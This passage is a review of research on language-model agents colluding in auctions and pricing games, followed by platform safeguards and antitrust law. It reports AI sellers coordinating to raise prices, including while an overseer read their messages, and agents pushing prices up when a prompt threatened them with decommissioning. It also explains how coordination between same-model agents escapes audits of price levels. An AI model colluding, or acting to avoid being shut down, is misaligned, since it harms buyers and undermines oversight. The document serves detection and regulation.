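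A standard calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose n bidders share a gain of g per round equally, and each puts weight γ on the next round relative to the current one. A bidder that accepts early takes all of g once, but cooperation then ends and it gains nothing more. Holding out is worthwhile only if

(g/n) / (1 − γ) ≥ g, or γ ≥ 1 − 1/n

γ must be at least 0.5 for two bidders and at least 0.9 for ten. Tolety derives a threshold for the Dutch auction and finds that the models' behavior is consistent with it.

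In a double auction, buyers and sellers both name prices, and a trade takes place when a buyer's bid is at least as high as a seller's asking price. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five buyers and five sellers trade for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and the benchmark price was $90. Each agent could trade only one lot per round but had no budget limit. The table shows results for GPT-4.1 agents.

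| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers cannot exchange messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Sellers can exchange messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with an overseer reading them | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure from management | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could exchange messages coordinated more and asked for higher prices, but the average trade price was not clearly above the benchmark (95% confidence interval $88.06 to $92.87). They also seem to have lost sales. The averages imply roughly 40 trades with messages and 80 without, out of a possible 150, although the profit ranges overlap.

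A paragraph in the prompt had a much larger effect on price. It told each seller that management was tracking its average price and would "decommission" it if margins were too low. Prices rose to about $96 whether or not an overseer was reading the messages. This may not be collusion in the strict sense. With equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price between $80 and $100 would clear the market, so sellers could also reach $96 by each bargaining hard on their own.

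The choice of model made a smaller difference. Prices averaged $91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers, $88.63 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $89.37 with a mixture. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports much wider variation between models in a double auction with optional messages. The share of games that scored 7 or more for illegality ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. These scores measure the agents' conduct, not how much buyers lost. Some agents took turns at the profitable trades.

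In Lotfi and colleagues' simulated electricity market, sellers pushed prices above the Nash equilibrium by exploiting the fact that buyers' only alternative was more expensive. The sellers' share of the gains was still growing when the simulation ended.

### Sellers with different goals or data

Keppo and colleagues tested whether high prices persist when agents differ. They used the pricing game from Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning experiments, with agents based on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each condition had 10 runs of up to 1,000 rounds. The sellers had no budgets. The benchmark was the competitive price of $1.47.

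Two agents instructed to value future profit charged 22% more than the benchmark. This gap fell to 10% when one of them was instructed to consider only the current round. It fell to 7% when both had the original instructions but one had no access to its rival's past prices. In that case, the agent without the data kept its price near $1.60, and the other settled just below it.

These differences mattered less in a repeat with GPT-5-mini, which had five runs per condition. Prices were 57% above the benchmark with two similar agents, and most of that increase remained when the agents had different time horizons (36%) or unequal data (42%). The similar agents' price was $2.31, well above the monopoly price of $1.92, so they would have earned more by charging less.

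Keppo and colleagues also report that adding sellers breaks up collusion, but their percentages understate how high prices stayed because they compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers, even though the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The last two columns are calculated from their demand formula using the actual number of sellers.

| Sellers | Price | Reported increase | Competitive price for this number | Increase over that price |
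|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price for their market, and four achieved about the same percentage markup over the competitive price as two. With five sellers, prices never settled. The 15% increase for five sellers is based on the average of the lowest price in the final round, so the true increase was larger. Adding sellers still made agreement slower and less stable.

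Pairing a language model with a trained Q-learner kept prices within 2% of the benchmark if the Q-learner had stopped learning, and within 8% if it was still learning. Model size hardly affected prices. A 32-billion-parameter agent paired with a 14-billion-parameter one charged 21% more than the benchmark, although they took more than twice as long to settle as two large agents.

An instruction to avoid collusion brought GPT-5-mini's prices down to about $1.04 in most conditions, close to the production cost of $1. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors in which sellers chose quantities instead of prices. In that experiment, by contrast, a ban written into the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

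### When rivals use the same model

Two agents that run on the same model may make the same choices at the same time, even if neither reacts to the other. In an auction, this lowers the seller's revenue. Suppose two agents each bid 0.40 half the time and 0.80 the other half in a first-price auction. If they choose independently, at least one bids 0.80 in three quarters of the auctions, and the seller receives 0.70 on average. If they always choose the same bid, the seller receives 0.60 on average. Each agent bids 0.80 half the time in both cases, so an auditor who checks agents one at a time cannot detect that their bids match.

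*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) argues that audits of price levels miss this kind of coordination by design, and tests for it with models from 19 developers. The test predicts each bid from known information, then measures whether the unexplained parts of two agents' bids move together. It compares pairs of agents running on the same model with pairs running on different models. The result depends on the prediction, because the unexplained parts may also move together when both agents react to something the auditor left out. The researchers therefore used three prediction methods of increasing strength.

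Shared models could also raise prices in the long run. The research site OpenTrain summarizes a theoretical analysis of two sellers that use the same pre-trained model. Its two parameters are the model's tendency to recommend high prices, which changes with retraining, and how closely the model's answers follow that tendency. Once answers are consistent enough, collusion can become the long-run outcome. Settings that make answers more reproducible, which most owners would want, can therefore make collusion more likely.

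Agents can collude even when they run on different models. Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors compared pairs drawn from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to Lee, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

### Who leads and who profits

Lee's own experiment put four sellers in each market and varied which models ran them. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 rounds, and the sellers had no messages or budgets. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. In the table, 0% means the competitive profit and 100% means the monopoly profit.

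| Models in the market | Profit gain | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini only | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT only | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
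| Claude and GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT sellers earned less than the competitive profit mainly because they charged so much that many customers bought nothing. A low profit gain therefore doesn't necessarily mean that buyers got a good deal.

Mixed markets averaged a profit gain of 31% and single-model markets 40%, but the difference is not statistically significant. Lee argues that which models are in a market matters more than whether they differ. Among the two-model markets, the three with Gemini had higher profits than the average of the single-model markets for the same models, and the three without it had lower profits. The market with one of each model also had lower profits, even though it included Gemini. This pattern is only suggestive, since none of the seven differences remains significant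 in Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons.

Gemini kept prices high because it started high and stopped lowering its price early. It opened at 3.00 in every run, while Claude always opened at 2.50. Prices fell during the first 30 rounds, and Gemini's settled highest. After that, when a rival newly undercut it, Gemini lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time. Its rivals could charge a few cents less and take more sales. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT.

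Fish and colleagues found something similar when two agents ran the same model with different instructions. The agent with the more cautious instructions charged more than its rival and earned less. The equivalent in an auction would be an agent that keeps its bids low while a rival bids slightly more and wins most of the slots. An owner whose agent helps hold prices down may therefore gain less from the low prices than its competitors do.

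### Newer models and missing budgets

The pricing results also hold for newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.2 in 21 runs. Prices averaged 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. Lee tested models on sale in September 2026, but only the cheapest ones from each provider.

The auction results have less support. The evidence that wording affects first-price bids comes from GPT-4 runs in March 2024, and Fish and colleagues did not repeat that part with GPT-5.2. Agrawal and colleagues' models date from early 2025. Lotfi and colleagues provide newer evidence of high prices in double auctions, but there the sellers gained at the bidders' expense.

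Budgets did not bind in the first-price, Dutch or double-auction experiments of Fish, Tolety and Agrawal and their colleagues, or in the pricing games. These studies therefore can't show whether a language model would pace its spending or mistake a rival's shortage of money for cooperation. Models in R³-Bench tended to spend too much on early problems, which is a reason for concern, but they had no rivals.

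### Auctions for the steps of a task

Auctions can also decide which agent carries out the next step of a task. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), each agent buys an unfinished task, does one step and sells it to the next. The agent that completes the task collects the reward.

Suppose the reward for finishing a task is $1 and the last step costs 10 cents. The task is then worth up to 90 cents to the agent that can finish it. If a rival would pay 80 cents, the agent has to bid slightly more, so the seller, which did the previous step, receives about 80 cents. If that step cost the seller 5 cents, it could have paid up to 75 cents for the task without losing money. Part of the final reward can therefore reach the agents that did the earlier steps.

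Without a rival, the last agent can bid almost nothing. The agent before it then can't cover its 5 cents and drops out, which may leave another agent without a rival one step earlier. Bidding also fails when two agents are exact copies, because both bid the full 90 cents and the winner gains nothing, so neither owner has a reason to take part. Gemp and colleagues show the first failure in simulations and support the second by argument.

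They compare three payment rules.

| Format | Winning agent pays | Previous agent receives | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Its own bid | The same amount | Agents must learn how far below value to bid |
| Second-price | Second-highest bid | Highest bid | The platform pays the difference |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | Second-highest bid | The same amount | Earlier agents may receive too little |

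The simulated task was to translate a text through a chain of languages for a reward of $1. With one agent per language pair, the first-price and credit-conserving markets collapsed. The second-price market needed a subsidy of up to $0.88 for a single sale. With several agents per pair whose costs differed slightly, the first-price market found the cheapest route without a subsidy.

The language models in this system do the work but don't choose the bids. Each agent has a small neural network that estimates v, the expected resale price minus the cost of the step, and then bids a fraction ξ of it. The researchers tested four ways to learn ξ in first-price auctions:

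- **Mirror descent** multiplies ξ by e^(−η) after a win and by e^η after a loss, where η is the step size. It resembles a pacing rule that responds to wins instead of spending.
- **Thompson sampling** bids a random guess of the lowest winning bid, drawn from its current beliefs.
- **The Bayes-optimal rule** uses the same beliefs to choose the bid with the highest expected profit.
- **PPO**, a standard reinforcement-learning method, favors bids that earned more than the agent's recent average.

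With two agents per language pair, only mirror descent and PPO kept the market working. With four, all the methods did.

The choice of method mattered more in a test where agents, all running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, bought searches of news, medical, encyclopedia and social-media texts to answer questions. The market answered 73.4% of questions correctly with mirror descent but only 40.0% with PPO. As competition grew, even a winning bid earned less than the agent's earlier average, so PPO penalized it and the agents bid too low.

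A single Flash-Lite agent that planned its own searches scored 48.4%, and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.8%. The market cost 0.10 cents per question, compared with 0.035 cents for the single small agent and 1.06 cents for the large one. The market was trained on many questions and the single agents were not, which may explain some of its advantage. On another set of questions, the market was about as accurate as the single small agent (85.0% against 84.8%) and cost about eight times as much. Most of that cost came from a central model that scored, at every step, how useful each agent would be.

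In a test on competition mathematics with Gemini 3.5 Flash, agents bid either to improve a solution or to submit it. The market solved 74.8% of the problems, while a model prompted to decide when to stop solved 72.6%. Both used about the same number of improvements.

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) studies a larger market with a single step, in which 112 language models compete to answer each query. A model's value for a query is its estimated chance of a correct answer minus its cost, and its simulated bid may not exceed that value. According to Gemp and colleagues, such markets achieve high welfare when competition is strong enough.

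None of Gemp and colleagues' four bidding methods accounts for a budget, and each agent considers only the profit from its current purchase. An agent that had to pay for many tasks before collecting any rewards would also need to pace its spending. The researchers leave collusion between agents to future work.

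## Choosing safeguards and assigning responsibility

Four parties can act when learning agents bid too low: the agent's builder, its owner, the auction platform and the competition authority. The builder decides how the agent learns, the owner writes its instructions, and the platform sets the rules and sees every bid. The authority can investigate all of them, but under cartel law it looks for an agreement, and agents that learn separately may not have made one.

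### What the builder can change

A builder could use only domination-avoiding methods, but these guarantee little in auctions and can't save money for better slots. The builder would give up less by keeping rivals' past bids out of the agent's memory. An agent can't punish a rival without some sign of what the rival did, and the μ rule doesn't use those bids anyway. In first-price auctions, rivals' past bids help an agent learn what to bid, but it doesn't need to know who made them.

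A builder that serves competing owners should also keep each owner's values, budgets and bids out of the other owners' agents. This separation slows learning. An agent that learns from one owner's auctions has estimation errors about twice as large as one that pools data from four similar owners.

US authorities have already imposed a limit of this kind on RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords. Under a November 2025 settlement, which doesn't ban pricing software, RealPage may use only rental data at least 12 months old and may not report rents for any area smaller than a state. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, described the terms in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*.

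Separating the data doesn't help if the agents run on the same language model and make the same choices. Using different models may not prevent collusion either.

### What the owner can control

An owner controls a language-model agent mainly through its instructions, and in the GPT-4 auctions a single sentence in those instructions lowered bids. Owners should therefore keep dated copies of every prompt, along with the model version, the agent's notes and its bids.

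*Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) proposes that firms disclose their prompts and test differently worded versions before using them. In the paper's small experiment, two Gemini agents chose how much of two products to make. Each agent specialized in one product after two rounds when the prompt was about efficiency, but they had only partly specialized after five rounds when it was about beating the competitor. This is weak evidence of collusion, because specialization can also be efficient.

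An owner can also tell the agent not to collude but has to test whether this works, because such instructions succeeded in one of the earlier pricing experiments and failed in another. Supervising the agent's decisions has similar limits. Anto and Vazquez found in *Oversight is Not Compliance* that the best way to supervise price decisions differed from model to model.

Logs are cheap to store, but they can become evidence against their owner. Glad notes that automated bids, settings changes and queries to a language model all leave records. Many engineers and salespeople may also know how a shared tool works, and any of them could report it. In January 2026, the Justice Department paid its first antitrust whistleblower reward, $1 million, for information that led to charges of bid rigging in online used-vehicle auctions.

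### What the platform can change

A platform decides what bidders learn about one another. Hiding past prices from one of two language-model sellers lowered their markup, but with GPT-5-mini most of the markup remained. Hiding too much also makes honest bidding harder. In first-price auctions, the known regret bound over 10,000 rounds roughly doubles, ignoring constants, if an agent sees the highest rival bid in only some rounds instead of all of them.

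A reasonable compromise is to publish the lowest bid that would have won, without names. The earlier experiments give only mixed evidence that this raises bids. With only two bidders, the loser learns exactly what its rival bid.

A reserve price limits the seller's losses from collusion without requiring anyone to prove it. Suppose two bidders have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they compete in a second-price auction without a reserve, the seller earns 0.33 on average. If they collude so that only the bidder with the higher value bids, the seller earns nothing. With a reserve of 0.5, the colluding bidders pay 0.5 in three quarters of the auctions, so the seller earns 0.375 on average. But the reserve also leaves a quarter of the slots unsold, which loses 12.5% of the total value even if the bidders don't collude.

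Reserves work less well when budgets are tight. The shoe shop already spends its whole $200, so a reserve that doubles its price from 10 to 20 cents halves the slots it wins without raising revenue. Setting reserves from bidders' own past bids also gives them a reason to bid low.

The platform can also run the diagnostic tests for collusion on copies of the agents. The main drawback is time. If a run with language models takes two to three days, testing ten prompts ten times each would take 200 to 300 days of computing, although the tests can run in parallel. The platform has to repeat them when owners change models or prompts. Since the platform usually earns more when bids rise, an outside auditor should check any accusation it makes.

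### Markets where some participants opt out

A platform can also make it easy for people to bid without an agent. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies what happens to collusive prices when some sellers stop using AI agents. In its model, N sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to make, prices range from 0 to 1, and the cheapest seller makes the sale. The AI agents play an equilibrium of the repeated game, and their threats to punish undercutting can keep the price at 1. A human who takes over from an agent follows a no-regret strategy.

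Suppose the sellers share sales equally at a price of 1, so that each earns 1/N per round. Because this is an equilibrium, a seller that switches strategy can't earn more than 1/N. If it has no regret, no fixed price would have earned it more than that either. A fixed price p makes a sale whenever every rival charges more than p, so this can happen in at most a fraction 1/(Np) of the rounds. Adding up over all values of p shows that the average market price is at most

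(1 + ln N) / N

This limit is 0.85 for two sellers, 0.33 for ten and 0.06 for a hundred. Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium that reaches it. When profits are unequal, the same limit holds up to a constant factor if the human's profit was at or below the median. If the most profitable seller switches, however, the price can stay close to 1. Collina and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators audit less profitable sellers too.

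With M ≥ 2 human sellers, the price is at most about M/e^(M−1), whatever the other sellers do. This bound is about 0.74 for two human sellers and 0.09 for five.

High prices can persist despite a single human participant if the agents know who has switched and choose new strategies. The price can then stay close to 1 with any number of sellers. More capable agents may be able to adapt this way, so human participants are a less dependable safeguard against them.

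A first-price auction for one item is equivalent to this game, with the winner's profit in place of the price. If ten bidders value an item at 1 and collude to pay almost nothing, a single human bidder would raise the average payment to at least 0.67. The model has no budgets, though, and a human bidder who runs out of money can no longer keep prices competitive.

### When the law finds an agreement

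Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, restated that similar conduct by competitors isn't enough to show an agreement, because each may be pursuing its own interest. A plaintiff without direct proof needs further evidence, such as a motive to conspire or actions against a firm's own interest.

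This law probably would not cover two Q-learners that punish each other for competing. If each owner only set its agent to maximize profit, the owners have not agreed to anything with each other, even if the outcome is the same as a cartel's.

The case is different when competitors use a common agent. US courts call the agent the hub, its clients the spokes and an agreement among the clients the rim. An arrangement with a rim can count as price fixing or bid rigging, which is illegal whatever its effects. If there is no rim, the clients only have separate contracts with the agent, and courts generally weigh the harms of those contracts against their benefits.

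Suppose two shoe shops hire the same agency, which holds back one shop's bid to help the other. If neither shop knows about this, there is probably no "rim", meaning an agreement between the shops themselves. If both know that the agency holds back whichever shop values a slot less, and each accepts this because the other does, they probably do have such an agreement.

*Cornish-Adebiyi* concerns Atlantic City casino-hotels that used the same pricing software. Guests alleged that the hotels gave the software current private data on prices and occupancy, and charged the rate it recommended 90% of the time. A lower court dismissed the claim because it found no "rim", meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves, but the Third Circuit appeals court revived it in July 2026. Less than a year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a complaint involving Las Vegas casino-hotels,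 as the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026).

A shared bidding agent always follows its own recommendations, so a similar case about auctions would probably depend on whose private data shaped the bids and what the owners knew. In Glad's view, intent lies in the human decision to contribute to a system and rely on it. An owner therefore can't avoid responsibility by saying it merely followed the model.

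### Could the law ban signals instead?

If separate learners have no agreement, a regulator might try to stop their algorithms from exchanging any valuable information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that such a ban is incompatible with a broad class of learning. They count information as valuable if an agent that acts on it earns more than any fixed action would have.

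Their argument starts with one learner in a changing environment. Here is a version with 1,000 rounds.

| Payoff per round | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 500 rounds | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Last 500 rounds | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the learner has zero swap regret. It must play action 1 throughout the first half, because the environment might never change, and it gains 250. In the second half, it can play action 1 at most 250 times, because otherwise it would have done better by playing action 3 every time it played action 1. It must play action 2 in the remaining rounds, since that beats action 3. Its total is therefore at least 250, while no fixed action would have earned more than 0. The learner does better because its choice of action carries information about its environment.

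Hartline and colleagues then replace the environment with a second learner that shifts gradually between actions, as multiplicative weights does. They construct games in which the two learners generate valuable information just by playing. Banning all such information would therefore rule out learning with low swap regret, even though low swap regret protects agents from exploitation and leads to competitive prices in standard pricing games.

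The proof relies on specially constructed games. In some first-price auctions, learners reach a Nash equilibrium, where signals have no value in this sense. Regulators can also reply that the law need not go so far. Hartline and colleagues criticize California's 2025 law on pricing algorithms, the California Legislature's *AB 325* (2025), but it prohibits shared algorithms only where there is a conspiracy or coercion. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) reports that lawmakers dropped an earlier plan to ban algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data. According to a legislative analysis quoted in Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, businesses using their own proprietary tools "remain unaffected".

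A regulator can therefore restrict the private data that rivals pool without restricting what each agent learns from its own results. Hartline and colleagues recommend closer scrutiny of shared vendors and data. They also suggest statistical tests of algorithms in use, with legal protection for those that pass. In markets with budgets, such a test would have to allow for saving, because an agent that isn't colluding can still have high regret if it saves money for better slots that never come.

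### The rules at the end of 2026

The UK CMA's March 2026 statement, *AI and collusion*, distinguishes four cases. The first is using software to carry out an explicit cartel, which is plainly illegal, as when two online poster sellers used pricing software to avoid undercutting each other. The second is exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm, which can also be illegal, and the vendor can be liable as well as its clients. The third is algorithms that react predictably to rivals. Here the ban on cartels, known as Chapter I, applies only if the conduct amounts to an agreement or a "concerted practice", a looser form of coordination. The fourth is AI systems that learn to coordinate without anyone intending it.

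When agents learn separately, the CMA can also open a market investigation and impose remedies without showing that the firms reached any understanding. A firm that breaks the cartel ban can be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban. It covers agreements and concerted practices, including those that fix "purchase or selling prices", so it applies to bidders. Firms may still adapt independently to what they see their rivals do. In the 2016 *Eturas* case, travel agencies shared a booking system whose operator had sent them a message about a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it or rebutted the presumption with other evidence.

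US federal law also applies to bidders. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that a manager pleaded guilty in August to conspiring to rig bids for cattle bought at auction. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), warns contractors to expect scrutiny of bid-preparation tools that take in competitors' data. Federal guidance on pricing algorithms is less settled. In July, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were still revising the 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) has urged the agencies to require evidence of coordination beyond competitors' use of the same software.

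California's law may reach bidders too, because it defines "price" to include money "given in payment". A platform's own bidding agent could count as a common pricing algorithm if it serves many advertisers and uses their competitors' data, but using it is illegal only where there is a conspiracy or coercion. The law excludes "the end consumer of a product or service" from the persons it covers, and an advertiser might argue that it is the end consumer of ad space. Plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

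Other local rules cover only sellers' prices. New York State's law concerns residential rents, according to *AB 325 and SB 763* by Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith. New York City's council voted in November 2026 to ban companies from using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same goods, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*.

| Rule | Whose prices it reaches | What it requires |
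|---|---|---|
| UK cartel ban (Chapter I) | Sellers and bidders | Agreement or concerted practice |
| UK market investigation | Sellers and bidders | Harm to competition, but no agreement |
| EU Article 101 | Sellers and bidders | Agreement or concerted practice |
| US Sherman Act, Section 1 | Sellers and bidders | Agreement |
| California AB 325 | Sellers, probably bidders | Shared algorithm, plus conspiracy or coercion |
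| New York State law | Landlords | Algorithmic setting of residential rents |
| New York City measure | Sellers | Personal data used to vary prices |
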